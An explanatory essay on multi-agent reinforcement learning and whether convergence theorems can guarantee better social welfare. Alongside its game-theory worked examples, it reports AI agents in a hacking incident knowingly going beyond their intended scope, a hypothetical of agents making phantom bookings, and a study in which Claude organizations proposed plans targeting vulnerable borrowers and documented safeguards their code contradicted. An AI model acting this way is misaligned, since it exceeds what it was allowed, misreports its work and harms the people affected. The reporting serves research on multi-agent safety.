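# Can cooperative multi-agent learning be guaranteed to improve social welfare?

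## What would it mean to guarantee that learning agents improve welfare?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. An agent can be any program that chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot's controller or a language model working in a team. What one agent gains depends on what the others do, so each agent can get better at responding to the others while the group as a whole does worse. This is hard to rule out in advance, partly because "guarantee" can refer to several different claims.

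In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent tries actions without being told which is right. It receives a number, the reward, after each action and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists game playing, robotics and healthcare among the method's uses. Developers also use it to fine-tune large language models, with rewards from human feedback or from programs that check the answers.

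### Many agents, many rewards

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a warehouse where a hundred mobile robots drive along the aisles, pick up items and deliver them to a work station. The standard model for such a problem is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of agents (the robots) and a set of states (where every robot is, what it carries and which orders are open). In each state every agent picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action. The game is called "Markov" because the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, regardless of what happened earlier. Each agent has its own reward function, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

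Write π for the joint policy, the collection of all the agents' policies. Agent i's return is its discounted sum of rewards, and its expected return is

$$U_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Social welfare is the sum of these over the agents, W(π) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(π). It includes only what the designer wrote into the reward functions, so the people who work in the building count only if those functions reflect them.

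The designer of the warehouse can reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or reward all hundred whenever any of them completes an order. The second option makes the model a cooperative Markov game. Every robot then ranks the joint policies in the same order, so there is no conflict over which is best. If their rewards differ, a change can help one robot and hurt another. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Robots have trouble learning from a shared reward because they can't tell from it which robot earned it. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they bring social dilemmas, in which what is rational for each agent is bad for all.

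Both versions are also difficult to guarantee because when one robot changes its policy, the environment changes for the others. The classical convergence proofs for a single learner assume that the environment does not change in this way. They would apply if one robot learned while the other ninety-nine kept their policies fixed, but not if all hundred learned at once.

### Equilibrium and regret

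Suppose two of the robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to the side or drive down the middle. If both keep to the side, they pass slowly and earn 6 each. If only one takes the middle, it earns 7, and the other has to stop and earns 2. If both take the middle, they jam and earn nothing. This is the game of chicken with the payoffs from Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), though the corridor is not from that paper. The highest achievable welfare is 12, when both robots keep to the side.

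A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no single agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, with π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i,

$$U_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\le U_i(\pi)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

The outcome where both robots keep to the side fails this test, since either could move to the middle and earn 7 instead of 6. The corridor has three Nash equilibria, all with welfare below the 12 that the robots get when both keep to the side. In two of them, one robot always takes the middle and the other always gives way, which gives a welfare of 9. In the third, each robot keeps to the side with probability 2/3, and average welfare is about 9.33.

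Many learning rules aim at something easier than a Nash equilibrium, namely low regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed policy in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)=\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^{t})-U_i(\pi^{t})\big].$$

A learner has "no regret" if this total grows more slowly than T, so the average per round shrinks to zero. The comparison holds the other agents' past moves fixed. Albrecht and colleagues point out that it therefore does not measure what would really have happened, because agents that adapt would have responded to the change. For games with many states, *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) defines a weighted version of regret at each state and time step.

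The corridor example shows how little this guarantees about welfare. Suppose robots A and B meet five times. A takes the middle alone twice, B takes it alone twice, and once they jam. A earns 7 + 7 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 18. Against the same moves by B, A would also have earned 18 by always keeping to the side, and 14 by always taking the middle. So A's regret is zero, and by symmetry so is B's. If they repeat this cycle forever, neither has any regret, but their combined welfare averages 7.2 per meeting, less than the 7.5 averaged by two robots that each toss a coin at every meeting.

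The pattern those two robots have fallen into is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution σ over joint actions that no agent gains by leaving for a fixed action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[R_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[R_i(a)\big]\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every fixed action } a_i'.$$

Let σ be the record of play over T rounds. Agent i's regret divided by T is the most it could gain by leaving σ for a fixed action. If this gain goes to zero for every agent, σ approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) gives the version for Markov games, with policies in place of single actions.

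A Nash equilibrium has to be a product policy, in which each agent draws its action independently. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) notes that this is the only difference between Nash and coarse correlated equilibria, so every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated one. Dropping the requirement can raise welfare as well as lower it. Suppose a traffic light over the corridor sends both robots to the side half the time and gives each the middle a quarter of the time. Neither robot gains by ignoring it, and welfare rises to 10.5, which Garrido-Merchán shows to be the most that any such signal can achieve in this game. Welfare at coarse correlated equilibria in this corridor thus ranges from 7.2 to 10.5, and a proof that learners reach one of them does not narrow that range.

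### When each agent sees only part of the state

So far every robot has known the full state of the warehouse, but real robots know only what their own sensors report. A cooperative Markov game in which each agent sees only part of the state is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In a Dec-POMDP, an agent's policy can depend only on its own history of observations. To predict what happens next, a robot has to estimate both the state of the warehouse and what the other robots have seen, since their actions depend on it.

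Garrido-Merchán's worked example with two rescuers and two doors also applies to robots choosing between corridors. Suppose two robots face two corridors, one of which is blocked, with equal odds. Each robot has a private sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. The pair scores 10 if both choose the open corridor, −10 if both choose the blocked one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who reads both sensors and directs both robots averages 6.0. If the penalty is −2, robots that each follow their own sensor average 5.36. If it is −20, the best they can do is ignore their sensors and always take the same corridor, which averages 0. With the larger penalty, "the best achievable welfare" can therefore mean 6.0 or 0, depending on whether the comparison allows a planner who reads both sensors.

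### Five claims under one word

A theorem about learning agents may guarantee any of the following. For each guarantee, the last column gives an outcome it still allows in the original corridor, where the best welfare is 12.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Learning settles down | The joint policies approach some fixed joint policy | Both robots stuck in the middle, welfare 0 |
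| It settles at an equilibrium | The limit is a Nash equilibrium, or average play approaches a coarse correlated one | Welfare 9 in the Nash case, 7.2 in the coarse case |
| Monotonic improvement | W never falls from one update to the next | A halt at any level no lower than the start |
| A stated fraction | Final welfare is at least, say, 70 per cent of the best | A final welfare of 8.4 |
| Global optimality | Final welfare equals the best achievable | Long stretches of poor welfare on the way |

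Convergence is the weakest of these guarantees for welfare, because robots whose learning rate shrinks to zero will settle wherever they happen to be, however low the welfare there. It is also hard to confirm from a graph of returns. Albrecht and colleagues warn that returns can level off while the joint policy meets none of the usual definitions of convergence.

A joint policy that converges to a Nash equilibrium settles down by definition. The coarse version concerns the average of play over time, so the underlying policies may cycle forever, as those of the two no-regret robots did. Even when the agents share one reward, reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee any particular fraction of the best welfare. Garrido-Merchán proves this with a game in which two robots together earn 0 if both use the old corridor, earn K if both use the new one, and lose reward if they split up. Staying in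 the old corridor is a Nash equilibrium however large K is. Guaranteeing a stated fraction requires a separate theorem that bounds how bad the game's worst equilibrium can be (the price of anarchy).

Under monotonic improvement, welfare never falls. If rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, welfare also has an upper limit, so it must converge. But it can converge to a value far below the best possible, and the agents' policies may keep changing among joint policies with equal welfare.

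Global optimality implies any stated fraction of the best possible welfare, provided that welfare is positive. These fractions depend on where the designer sets zero. Adding 10 to every reward in the corridor turns a welfare of 9 out of 12 into 29 out of 32, though the robots drive exactly as before. Global optimality does not imply monotonic improvement, because a learner may have to try bad joint actions before it finds the good one. When all agents share one reward, the best outcome must be an equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by changing its behavior alone, everyone's return would rise and the outcome would not have been the best. When rewards differ, the best outcome may not be an equilibrium. In the corridor, each robot could gain by leaving the best outcome alone, so an algorithm guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium there will miss the optimum.

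### Compared with what, and on what assumptions

Whether learning improves welfare depends on the baseline. If the two robots start with coin tosses and learn their way to the equilibrium where one always takes the middle, welfare rises by a fifth, from 7.5 to 9. If they start instead from an engineer's sensible rule that keeps both to the side, each discovers that the middle yields 7. Should they end at the same equilibrium, welfare falls by a quarter, from 12 to 9. A guarantee might compare the result with the starting policy, the previous update, the system already in use, or the best achievable welfare. A comparison with the best achievable welfare must also state what the ideal planner is allowed to observe.

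Each guarantee also rests on assumptions about the game and the learning algorithm. A proof may require that the agents share a common reward, or that the game meets the looser condition of a Markov potential game, in which one function measures every agent's gain from changing its own policy. It may also require that all agents see the full state, or that they all run the same learning rule with suitably small steps. A warehouse that mixes robots from two manufacturers could violate the assumption of a shared learning rule without anyone noticing.

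The remaining assumptions concern data. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting it. With a simulator, the learner can try any action in any state. Online, it sees only what its own behaviour leads to. Offline, it has a fixed log of past behaviour, so if the logged robots never kept to the side, the log doesn't include the outcome worth 12. Early proofs were mostly asymptotic, meaning they described what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity, but they gave little idea of how many samples are needed. Finite-sample results state how many are enough to bring the error below a chosen threshold with high probability. Chen and colleagues derive theirs mainly for models with finitely many states and actions and no neural network. They report that sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings, even though most of this work concerns a single agent. With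 more agents, the number of joint actions grows exponentially, even if each agent has only a few actions. Three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and a hundred have more than 10⁷⁷.

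## Why do some researchers ask for proofs and not only for tests?

Most of what developers know about groups of AI agents comes from running the agents and measuring what happens. Some researchers think that such tests cannot establish that learning will improve welfare. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers increasingly train and deploy AI systems in groups.
2. Good behaviour by each system does not settle whether the group's outcome is good.
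3. Tests cover only a few of the partners and situations that a system will meet.
4. So a claim that a group of learning agents will improve welfare needs a theorem.

Few people defend the whole argument. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, but they put more weight on training environments that make cooperation learnable and measurable than on proofs. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems will soon interact widely and that aligning each of them is not enough. Their first recommendation is better evaluation. Hammond made a similar argument in a December 2023 talk of the same title, which ended with a general call for more work.

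The demand for formal criteria is older. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers kept inventing learning rules and checking whether they converged to a Nash equilibrium, without explaining what problem that would solve. They could make sense of five aims:

- computing equilibria
- describing how people or animals learn
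- finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other
- earning a high reward for one agent among others
- controlling a system through many cooperating agents

For cooperative control, they wanted researchers to judge a method by the value of the joint policy it reaches and by the computation, communication and time it needs. They called formal criteria essential but also wanted experiments, because many algorithms that meet formal criteria fail in practice, and some that don't meet them work.

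### From single systems to groups

The least controversial claim is that AI systems increasingly work in groups. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues pointed to groups of agents that already trade million-dollar assets or recommend actions to military commanders, though they called such systems rare. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) write that agents built on language models are widely deployed, but that it is unclear when a team outperforms a single agent. In August 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote that agents may come to interact with each other more than people do, before anyone understands what makes such interactions go well.

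There is less evidence that developers *train* these systems in groups. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, and a team of language models often consists of ready-made models with different instructions. A theorem about agents that learn together therefore does not automatically apply to agents that trained separately and interact only afterwards.

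Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market, can collude. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developer or user intends, does not prevent conflict, because perfectly aligned agents will still conflict if their users want incompatible things.

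*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to get its own users more seats. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the false demand. Tables end up empty even though the restaurants are fully booked and every system did well by its own objective.

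That story is invented, but a real incident in 2026 also involved pressure from other agents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an investigation by the evaluator METR into AI agents that took part in a hacking attack. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." This is weaker evidence of the effect of peer pressure than it may seem, because each of those agents also misbehaved individually. A cleaner test would compare the same model alone and in a team.

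### The same model, alone and in an organization

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They define an AI organization as a set of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. Their main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, where most of the researchers work.

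They wrote 12 tasks, each with a tension between business success and ethics. Ten put the model in a consultancy that answers a client's request for a business plan. The team based these ten on cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent, and its data show that some of its most profitable customers are poorer households and minority communities that often refinance or pay late fees. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns email each other, and one agent writes the final proposal. The single agent gets the same request and a list of the roles, and simulates the deliberation alone.

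The other two tasks go to a software team, in which a project manager splits up the work and coders approve each other's code. In the first, the team recommends 50 news articles to get as many views as possible, from a collection where fake news tends to get more views. In the second, it decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

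Every solution received two scores from 0 to 1, one for effectiveness and one for ethics. Language models graded the consultancy proposals, using a rubric from consulting competitions for effectiveness and eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution (Anthropic's published principles for the model) for ethics. The proposals' ethics score therefore measures how well they fit a developer's stated standard. For the software, the researchers ran the code on new data and measured views and misinformation, or cost and missed sepsis cases. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

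The table gives the organization's average score minus the single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and for the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Effectiveness, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Effectiveness, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (10 tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

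With Opus 4.1, the organizations were more effective and less ethical than the single agent on all three rows. In one run of the bank task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a different plan, which scored 2 out of 7 for effectiveness and 7 out of 7 for ethics. An organization's plan, which scored 5.5 for effectiveness and 2.5 for ethics, focused on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and included paperwork to defend this to regulators.

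Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a very high ethics score, so refusals alone could have produced the gap. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the single agents' lead on the consultancy tasks fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 and organizations 0.38 across 74 proposals. However, only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were crowdworkers without special training in ethics.

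Reading the transcripts suggests two causes, though these are less certain than the scores. The first is the division of labour. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did the job and ignored whatever their instructions left out. The second is that warnings had no effect. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the top 50, against 20 per cent for the single agent.

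The gap is also less general than it first seemed. An earlier version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported it across all settings. The later title changes "are" to "can be". Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size on the news task. In a summary of the study, Anthropic points out that teams also found some solutions with high ethics scores and medium business scores.

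This evidence supports the premise that good behaviour by each system does not guarantee a good outcome for the group. One model behaved acceptably alone but much worse in a group. When the researchers sampled 90 consultancies with different sizes and structures, the gap between individual and group behaviour barely depended on the structure.

The experiment doesn't show that theorems would fix the problem. Its agents did not learn, so no theorem about learning would have applied. A test found the problem, and a newer model largely removed it on two of the three rows. If the agents' shared reward had been the business score, the organizations would have had the higher welfare, and anyone relying on a proof that they maximize welfare would have approved the bank's plan.

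### What tests leave out

Tests are inadequate partly because there are too many possible teams to test. If 20 models are on the market, they can form 42,504 different teams of five, counting teams that use the same model more than once, before anyone varies the roles, instructions or tasks. Developers test hardly any of these teams. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation finds that current evaluations fail to measure what agents can do, or tend to do, in groups.

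A bigger sample would not fix everything, because a tested partner may behave differently once it has time to adapt. In an example from Shoham and colleagues, one agent picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell lists the row agent's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row agent one point more than Up against any fixed partner, so an agent that plays Down will score higher in every test against one. But a partner that learns will come to answer Down with Left, which gives payoffs of 2 and 1, and Up with Right, which gives 3 and 2. With a learning partner, the agent that plays Up therefore earns more than the one that plays Down, despite scoring lower in every test, and welfare is 5 instead of 3.

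Trivedi and colleagues put the general point in terms of the transition probabilities, the odds of each next state. A standard test treats these as fixed. Once a developer deploys a policy π, people and other systems adapt to it, so the probabilities come to depend on π itself:

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)\neq P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Once others change their behavior in response to a deployed system, data from before the deployment are out of date. The team expects this problem to grow as systems become more capable, because they will exploit the old patterns more and give everyone else more reason to change.

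### Why a theorem might help

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that nobody has tried. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from language model training, in which two policies compete to write the answer that people prefer. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons on average against *any* other policy in the class under study. Tests against a finite list of rivals could not establish this. However, the guarantee depends on a model of what people prefer, and it concerns a single language model, so it doesn't address the welfare of a group.

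The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants theory for a related reason. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda of AISI's Alignment Project, calls for methods that keep working as AI systems gain abilities that nobody anticipated. Results from tests of today's models can only be extrapolated to such systems. AISI also wants a better account of how limits on an agent's reasoning will affect what it does.

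Bandyopadhyay (2025), in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to defending the full argument, and gives an example of what a theorem can add. An AI agent may have to cooperate with a stranger from a population whose members are all rational and coordinate well with each other. Bandyopadhyay proves that knowing this about the population is not enough for the agent to work out what to do. In the same way, a visitor may know that all the local drivers are competent and keep to the same side of the road, without knowing which side. The agent has to watch members of the population interact. A tester could try a thousand partners without learning whether that was enough, but Bandyopadhyay proves an upper bound on how many observations the agent needs.

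Still, the step from "tests are incomplete" to "we need a theorem" is the weakest in the argument. Somebody has to check whether the real system meets the theorem's assumptions, and usually the only way to do that is to observe the system. For example, the economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that when an employer doesn't know what actions a worker has available, the best contract pays a fixed share of the output, assuming that no action could severely harm the employer. That assumption may be false for an AI system, and AISI's own agenda lists what to do without it as an open problem. A more defensible conclusion is that claims about welfare need both a theorem and evidence that its assumptions hold.

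### Objections

Some critics think the theorems will be too pessimistic or too far from real systems. A worst-case bound has to hold for every game in its class, including games that nobody will build. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied to Shoham and colleagues that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully frame. Shoham and colleagues had already partly agreed, pointing out that people who play the equilibrium strategy do not win rock-paper-scissors tournaments and that equilibrium analysis plays little role in many complex games. AISI is unsure which kind of equilibrium suits AI agents that can show each other their code.

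Theorists can make their bounds less pessimistic by assuming more. For instance, Bandyopadhyay's bound improves on a more naive method because it assumes that the partners are rational and coordinate well. The complaint about toy models is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues report that sharp results exist only in relatively basic settings, even for one agent, which suggests that the critics are largely right for now.

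Another objection is that engineers in other fields rely on tests rather than proofs, just as nobody proves mathematically that a new drug is safe. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, accept that groups of agents can go wrong in ways that individual agents don't, and call for simulations, benchmarks and evaluation frameworks. Trivedi and colleagues want test environments in which the other parties adapt.

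This is a strong objection, since tests have so far found the failures, but tests are much worse at ruling failures out. After a thousand runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even this limit holds only if future runs resemble the tested ones. That is often a fair assumption in drug trials, because most diseases don't change in response to the trial. But other learning agents do change in response to the system being tested, and a testbed with adaptive partners covers only the kinds of adaptation its designers thought to include.

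A third group of critics would rather work on institutions than on learning rules. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the same agents can settle into several stable patterns, some much better than others, and that societies need good processes for choosing among them. Chopra's *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (2026) argues from a fishing game that better interaction, not better reasoning, fixes coordination. Großmann doubts that general guarantees are available and wants political and institutional measures alongside technical ones. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of road pricing, which could leave drivers better off however skilled each of them is.

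The critics may well be right about where the largest gains are, but institutions also have rules, and people can prove theorems about those rules. The traffic light in the narrow corridor is a small institution, and Garrido-Merchán proves that no such signal can raise welfare above 10.5. AISI's agenda includes the design of such rules. These proofs leave out legitimacy, however. Trivedi and colleagues stress that an arrangement works only while the parties accept it, and a proof normally assumes that everyone is still taking part.

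Finally, a theorem about cooperative games may assume that conflicts between the agents are already settled. Carichon and colleagues describe AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company that have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, but each government wants its own citizens to come first, the company wants to keep costs down, and the charity wants to go where the need is greatest. A modeller who gives all four agents one shared reward has already settled this dispute for them, so any theorem about the resulting game leaves out the difficult negotiation. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that research on purely common interests would need to be complemented by research on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment matter.

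This objection seems correct for agents with different owners. It is weaker when one organization owns all the agents and sets their rewards, as in the warehouse. Shoham and colleagues had this case in mind when they wrote that equilibrium analysis rarely matters for cooperative control, since the agents are not free to depart from the algorithm they have been given. But the designer can still choose the wrong shared reward, and even with the right one, a hundred robots have to find the joint policy that maximizes it.

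## If all agents share one reward, does learning find the best joint outcome?

Suppose the warehouse owner has chosen the right shared reward. The simplest way to search for the best joint policy is for all the robots to keep adjusting their own policies at the same time, each in whatever direction raises their shared return. With small enough steps, this raises the shared return and leads towards a Nash equilibrium. But a game can have many equilibria, and the robots' starting policies affect which one they reach.

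### Potential games

The main convergence result covers a class of games that is broader than shared-reward games. A Markov potential game is a Markov game in which one function of the joint policy, the potential Φ, records every agent's gain from changing its own policy. If agent i alone changes its policy, and this turns the joint policy π into π′, then

$$\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)=U_i(\pi')-U_i(\pi).$$

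The two sides have to match for every agent, every such change and every starting state. When all agents share one reward, the shared return is a potential, so every cooperative Markov game is a Markov potential game.

The corridor game from earlier qualifies too, although its two robots have different rewards.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Welfare | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the side | 6 and 6 | 12 | 0 |
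| One takes the middle, the other gives way | 7 and 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Both take the middle | 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 |

A robot that moves to the middle gains 1 if the other keeps to the side and loses 2 if the other is already in the middle. The potential changes by the same amounts. It is highest when one robot is in the middle and the other keeps to the side, so robots that increase it can move away from the best outcome. This cannot happen in a cooperative game, because welfare is the shared return multiplied by the number of agents. The figures in the rest of this section are shared returns.

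With several states, it is harder to tell whether a game has a potential. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two states in which agent A earns 2 per step in one state and agent B earns 2 per step in the other, regardless of their actions, which only determine whether play switches state. Neither state contains any conflict over immediate rewards, but A wants to stay in the state B wants to leave. Whatever fixed action A picks, B can pick the one that moves play to B's state, and the game has no potential. The paper also gives a game that does have a potential even though, in one of its states, each agent's gain is the other's loss. Checking the rewards one state at a time can therefore wrongly suggest that a game has a potential or that it lacks one. A game does have a potential if every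 state has one and the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next.

### Convergence to an equilibrium

Leonardos and colleagues studied independent policy gradient. Each agent works out how its own return would change if it made each of its actions slightly more or less likely. It then changes its policy slightly in the direction that increases its return fastest, and adjusts the result so that the probabilities are valid. It needs to see the state and its own rewards, but doesn't need to know the other agents' policies.

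They proved that in a Markov potential game, agents that compute these slopes exactly will pass through an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². If the agents instead estimate the slopes from sampled runs, the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁶, and the guarantee holds only on average over the sampling.

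The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that all agents see the full state and update at the same time with the same small step size. The bound depends on how well the distribution of starting states covers the states that the agents' policies lead to. In the sampled version, each agent must also occasionally act at random so that it keeps trying every action.

The argument starts from a consequence of the definition. An agent's return equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies:

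$$U_i(\pi)=\Phi(\pi)+c_i(\pi_{-i}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_{\pi_i}U_i(\pi)=\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi(\pi).$$

Agent i can't affect the extra term, so the slope of its own return is one component of the slope of Φ. When every agent steps uphill on its own return, they together step uphill on Φ, without needing to know what Φ is. Adjusting each agent's probabilities separately gives the same result as adjusting them all together.

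Leonardos and colleagues then show that the slope of Φ cannot change too abruptly. If the step size is small enough, a step of length d therefore raises Φ by at least a fixed multiple of d². Since Φ has a maximum, the agents can't keep taking long steps. Within about 1/ε² updates they must take a very short one, which means Φ is almost flat there.

A flat point of Φ is an equilibrium if each agent sees the state and the starting states cover the other states well enough. When all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, where a policy with no uphill direction is optimal under these conditions. So if Φ is flat with respect to each agent's policy, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

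In a cooperative game, Φ is the shared return, so with exact slopes the method guarantees monotonic improvement and an approximate equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee global optimality, because the last step of the proof considers one agent at a time. Leonardos and colleagues point out that different equilibria can have different values, so the agents may stop at one below the maximum. They left open how far below the maximum that equilibrium could be, which is a question about the price of anarchy.

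The guarantee can also require a very large number of updates. The team's test game had 8 agents, 4 actions each, 2 states and a discount factor of 0.99. With rewards of at most 1, returns in such a game can reach 100. Even if ε and the remaining constants in the bound are set to 1, the formula gives about ten trillion updates. The team used a step size several thousand times larger than the theorem allows, and all ten runs still reached the expected equilibrium. The bound seems far too pessimistic for this game, but the theorem doesn't explain why those runs succeeded.

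*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tightens several of these bounds. In the original method, an agent learns slowly in states it rarely visits because the slope includes a factor for how often it visits them. Ding and colleagues removed that factor. With exact slopes, their method still needs about 1/ε² updates, but the bound no longer depends explicitly on the number of states, and it is even tighter when all agents share one reward. With sampled data, they reduced the bound from 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁵. This version works even with infinitely many states if each agent's estimated values are a weighted sum of known features.

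The original theorem guarantees that some joint policy along the way is close to an equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one. For two agents with a shared reward, Ding and colleagues also give a method whose joint policy approaches an equilibrium in the long run. The same method works when one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents don't have to know which kind of game they are in. All these improvements help agents reach an equilibrium more quickly or reliably, but none makes it more likely to be the best one.

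### A game with a worse equilibrium

*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-agent game small enough to solve completely. Each agent chooses a or b, and both receive the same reward.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 1 |

There is only one state, both agents see everything, and they agree completely about what is best. Let p be the probability that agent 1 plays a, and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected reward is

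$$J(p,q)=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p-q+3pq,$$

and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=3q-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=3p-1.$$

Agent 1 therefore gains by playing a more often only if agent 2 already plays a more than a third of the time, and the same holds for agent 2 with the roles swapped. If both play a less often than that, both learn to play b and end at (b,b), where the reward is 1. This is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switches to a alone gets 0. Even if both agents moved towards a together, their reward would fall at first. When both play a with probability x, the expected reward is 1 − 2x + 3x², which is below 1 for any x between 0 and 2/3.

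Both slopes are zero at p = q = 1/3, where the expected reward is 2/3. To see what kind of point this is, rewrite the reward as

$$J=\tfrac{2}{3}+3\left(p-\tfrac13\right)\left(q-\tfrac13\right).$$

The reward goes up if both probabilities rise or both fall from 1/3, and it goes down if one rises while the other falls. The point is therefore a saddle, like a mountain pass between two peaks.

The saddle also determines which starting points lead to which peak. Suppose the agents follow the exact slopes in continuous time, so that p changes at the rate 3q − 1 and q at the rate 3p − 1. Adding and subtracting these gives

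$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(p+q-\tfrac23\right)=3\left(p+q-\tfrac23\right),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(p-q)=-3(p-q).$$

The difference between p and q shrinks, while p + q moves away from 2/3 without crossing it. Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1, but this limit doesn't change where the pair ends up. The agents therefore reach (a,a) if p + q starts above 2/3, (b,b) if it starts below, and the saddle only if it starts at exactly 2/3.

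The possible starting points form a square with sides of length 1. Those with p + q below 2/3 form a triangle in one corner, with area ½ × (2/3)² = 2/9. If the agents start at a uniformly random point, they therefore end at the worse outcome with probability 2/9 and at the better one with probability 7/9. The average reward after learning is

$$\tfrac{2}{9}\cdot 1+\tfrac{7}{9}\cdot 2=\tfrac{16}{9}\approx 1.78,$$

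compared with 0.75 before learning and a best value of 2. Learning improves welfare a great deal on average here, and it never lowers it from any starting point, but more than a fifth of starts end with half of what the agents could have had.

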